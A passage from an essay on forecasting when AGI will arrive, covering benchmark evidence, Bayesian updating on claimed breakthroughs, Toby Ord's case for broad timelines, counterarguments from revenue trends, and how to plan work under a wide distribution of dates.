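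Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business, allows a closer comparison with people. Typical earnings rose from about $1,000 to $10,000 in a year, and the benchmark's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000. But some recent models did worse because their developers had trained them not to use ruthless business tactics, so a low score doesn't always mean low ability.

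The most direct evidence would show whether training on checkable tasks improves performance on tasks that nobody can check automatically. If it does, developers may reach AGI by doing more of what they already do. If it doesn't, models could become superhuman at programming but remain mediocre at management. Wiblin knew of no published measurement of this effect, though he thought the companies might have their own. He also wanted to know whether the gap between clean and messy tasks was shrinking, which is hard to measure because the two kinds of task have no common scale.

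Research judgement is also worth tracking, provided that the test is fair. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos suggested a better research direction than its staff 64% of the time, but in cases selected because the staff believed they had gone wrong. In cases where the staff thought they had chosen well, the model did better only 20% of the time. AI graders judged both sets of cases. A rise in the 20% figure would be stronger evidence of improving judgement than a rise in the 64% figure.

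### What an announced breakthrough is worth

A laboratory may announce that it has found the missing advance, such as a way for models to keep learning on the job. The announcement alone is weak evidence, because laboratories can be enthusiastic about methods that later fail to scale. In the earlier invented example, only about 12% of the methods that looked general went on to scale.

Suppose 12% is also the chance that the announced method scales. Other researchers then measure its gain at several model sizes, against a well-tuned baseline. The gain holds up in 80% of such tests when a method scales and in 20% when it doesn't. If the gain holds up, the chance that the method scales rises to 35%. If it holds up again in a second test, at larger sizes and with independent errors, the chance rises to 69%.

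If the method would supply the missing advance and raise the ten-year chance in the second scenario from 60% to 90%, the announcement alone raises the overall forecast from 61% to 62%, and the two tests raise it to 68%. A test at only one model size would deserve much less weight, since some gains shrink or reverse as models grow.

A jump in performance can also come from a larger model rather than a new method. When Anthropic released Mythos, the company's capability index rose by about six months' worth of progress in three months. Wiblin thought the model's size might explain the jump, because Mythos reportedly had about five times as many parameters as its predecessors. Over the next two months, the index rose at its old rate. Two data points can't establish the cause, and METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had accelerated, so the return to the old rate may not have lasted.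 Comparing models trained with equal compute would show how much of such a jump comes from better methods.

Counting breakthroughs can also mislead in the other direction, by causing forecasters to miss progress that happens without one. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written in early 2025, defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. It predicts that AGI within three or four years would require at least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models, probably including continual learning. But the coding agents that astonished programmers in late 2025, one of the most important changes of the period, arrived without visible progress on continual learning. As far as Wiblin could tell, they came from more scaling and reinforcement learning.

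### Ord's case for broad timelines

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people have disagreed for years, and each knows things the others don't. A forecaster who adopts a narrow range of dates must assume that nearly everyone whose forecast falls outside it is wrong.

Many of those people have broad distributions themselves. In early 2026 Kokotajlo, a leading proponent of short timelines, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would do so by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divides the forecast by American presidential terms, with 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. Preparing only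 for the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

Ord forecasts *transformative AI*, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval is 3 to 100 years. In July he still gave 2038, although he could not rule out its arrival within nine months. One of his reasons is that nobody knows how many abilities AI will still have to master after the current benchmarks.

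Ord suggests that mixing the 2023 distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil is a reasonable way to make a forecast. Mixing people's forecasts is easier than estimating weights for scenarios, but it hides why they disagree, which makes the result harder to update. Their disagreement also doesn't mean that everyone deserves equal weight. Some forecasters did much better than others in 2025 and 2026, and a mixture can give them more weight without ignoring the rest.

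### The case for a narrower forecast

Schubert (2026) argues in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* that trends now count against very long timelines. AI is improving quickly on benchmarks, and customer spending on it is growing rapidly. Very long timelines would require revenue growth to slow dramatically. Schubert does not rule this out, but he places the burden of proof on those who expect it.

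A commenter on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* objects that a trend predicts little without an explanation of what drives it. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew 300-fold in three years, from $100 million to $30 billion. Six more years at that rate would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion, over 24 times the output of the world economy. Another commenter replies that the trend would not have to last that long, because revenue of $10 trillion would already suggest something close to AGI. Reaching $10 trillion would still take about three more years of the same growth. The first commenter cites a leaked document in which Anthropic projected much slower growth, to about $150 billion in 2029.

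Schubert's argument mainly concerns the tail. Suppose it persuades a forecaster to change the weights in the example to 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The date by which AGI is 90% likely moves from 57 to 27 years away, which is a large change but still leaves a broad forecast. With weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, that date is 15 years away. Shifting from the original weights to these would take about four independent years of progress on trend, even ignoring that AGI had not arrived in those years. A forecaster who already used the progress of 2022 to 2026 to choose the original weights can't count those years again.

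Doubt about a model is a reason to move towards whatever one would believe without it, and that could be an earlier date. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) rejects the claim, made by an invented character named Humbali, that anyone who might be wrong should spread their probability more widely and therefore expect AGI later. Suppose the forecaster in the example thinks there is a 20% chance that the whole model is worthless. Their forecast of AGI within ten years falls from 61% to 51% if they would otherwise use the 12% from Laplace's rule, but only to 59% if they would otherwise use the 53% from Lindy's law. It would rise if their fallback estimate were above 61%.

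### Uncertainty as an excuse

A wide distribution can become a way to avoid examining evidence. Someone who assigns each observation the same probability under every scenario will never change their weights. Writing the probabilities down before the year begins makes this problem visible and also protects the forecast against changes of mood. According to Wiblin, many people in the industry were gloomy about AI in October 2025 and amazed by it in December, while a broad index of capabilities had been rising at about the same pace since late 2024.

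Ord also warns that a government minister who hears that experts find many dates credible may use this as an excuse to choose the most convenient one. Ord compares this to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting within a year and carries on as though it won't. The minister may also use the uncertainty as an excuse to wait until the experts agree, but they probably won't agree until AGI is very close, when only hasty measures would still be possible.

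### Planning under a wide distribution

The mayor needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts soon, and should also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case it erupts in ten years. Ord thinks governments do too little to prepare for AGI arriving early. People who already work on AI safety may instead bet too heavily on it.

Long projects lose less value than people often assume. Ord gives about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value, assuming it is worthless if transformative AI arrives first. The illustrative mixture gives a 42% chance of AGI within five years, so the book would keep 58%. It would still be the better choice if it did at least about 1.7 times as much good as a project that has its effect immediately.

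To choose between kinds of work, Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends multiplying the probability of each AGI date by how much good the work would do if AGI arrived then. Work aimed at early dates may do more good because fewer people are doing it and the danger of an AI takeover may be greater. In the mixture, AGI has a 42% chance of arriving within five years and a 58% chance of arriving later or never. Suppose one project helps only in the first case and another helps only in the second. The first project is the better choice if it would do more than about 1.4 times as much good in its case as the second would do in its own.

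Some actions are useful no matter when AGI arrives, and *Enough about AI timelines* recommends choosing those instead of changing strategy with every new model. Ord also recommends that people specialise, so that someone who can influence policy this year does that, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade takes it. A government or a large funder can check that somebody is preparing for each period in which AGI might plausibly arrive, so that no individual has to prepare for all of them.
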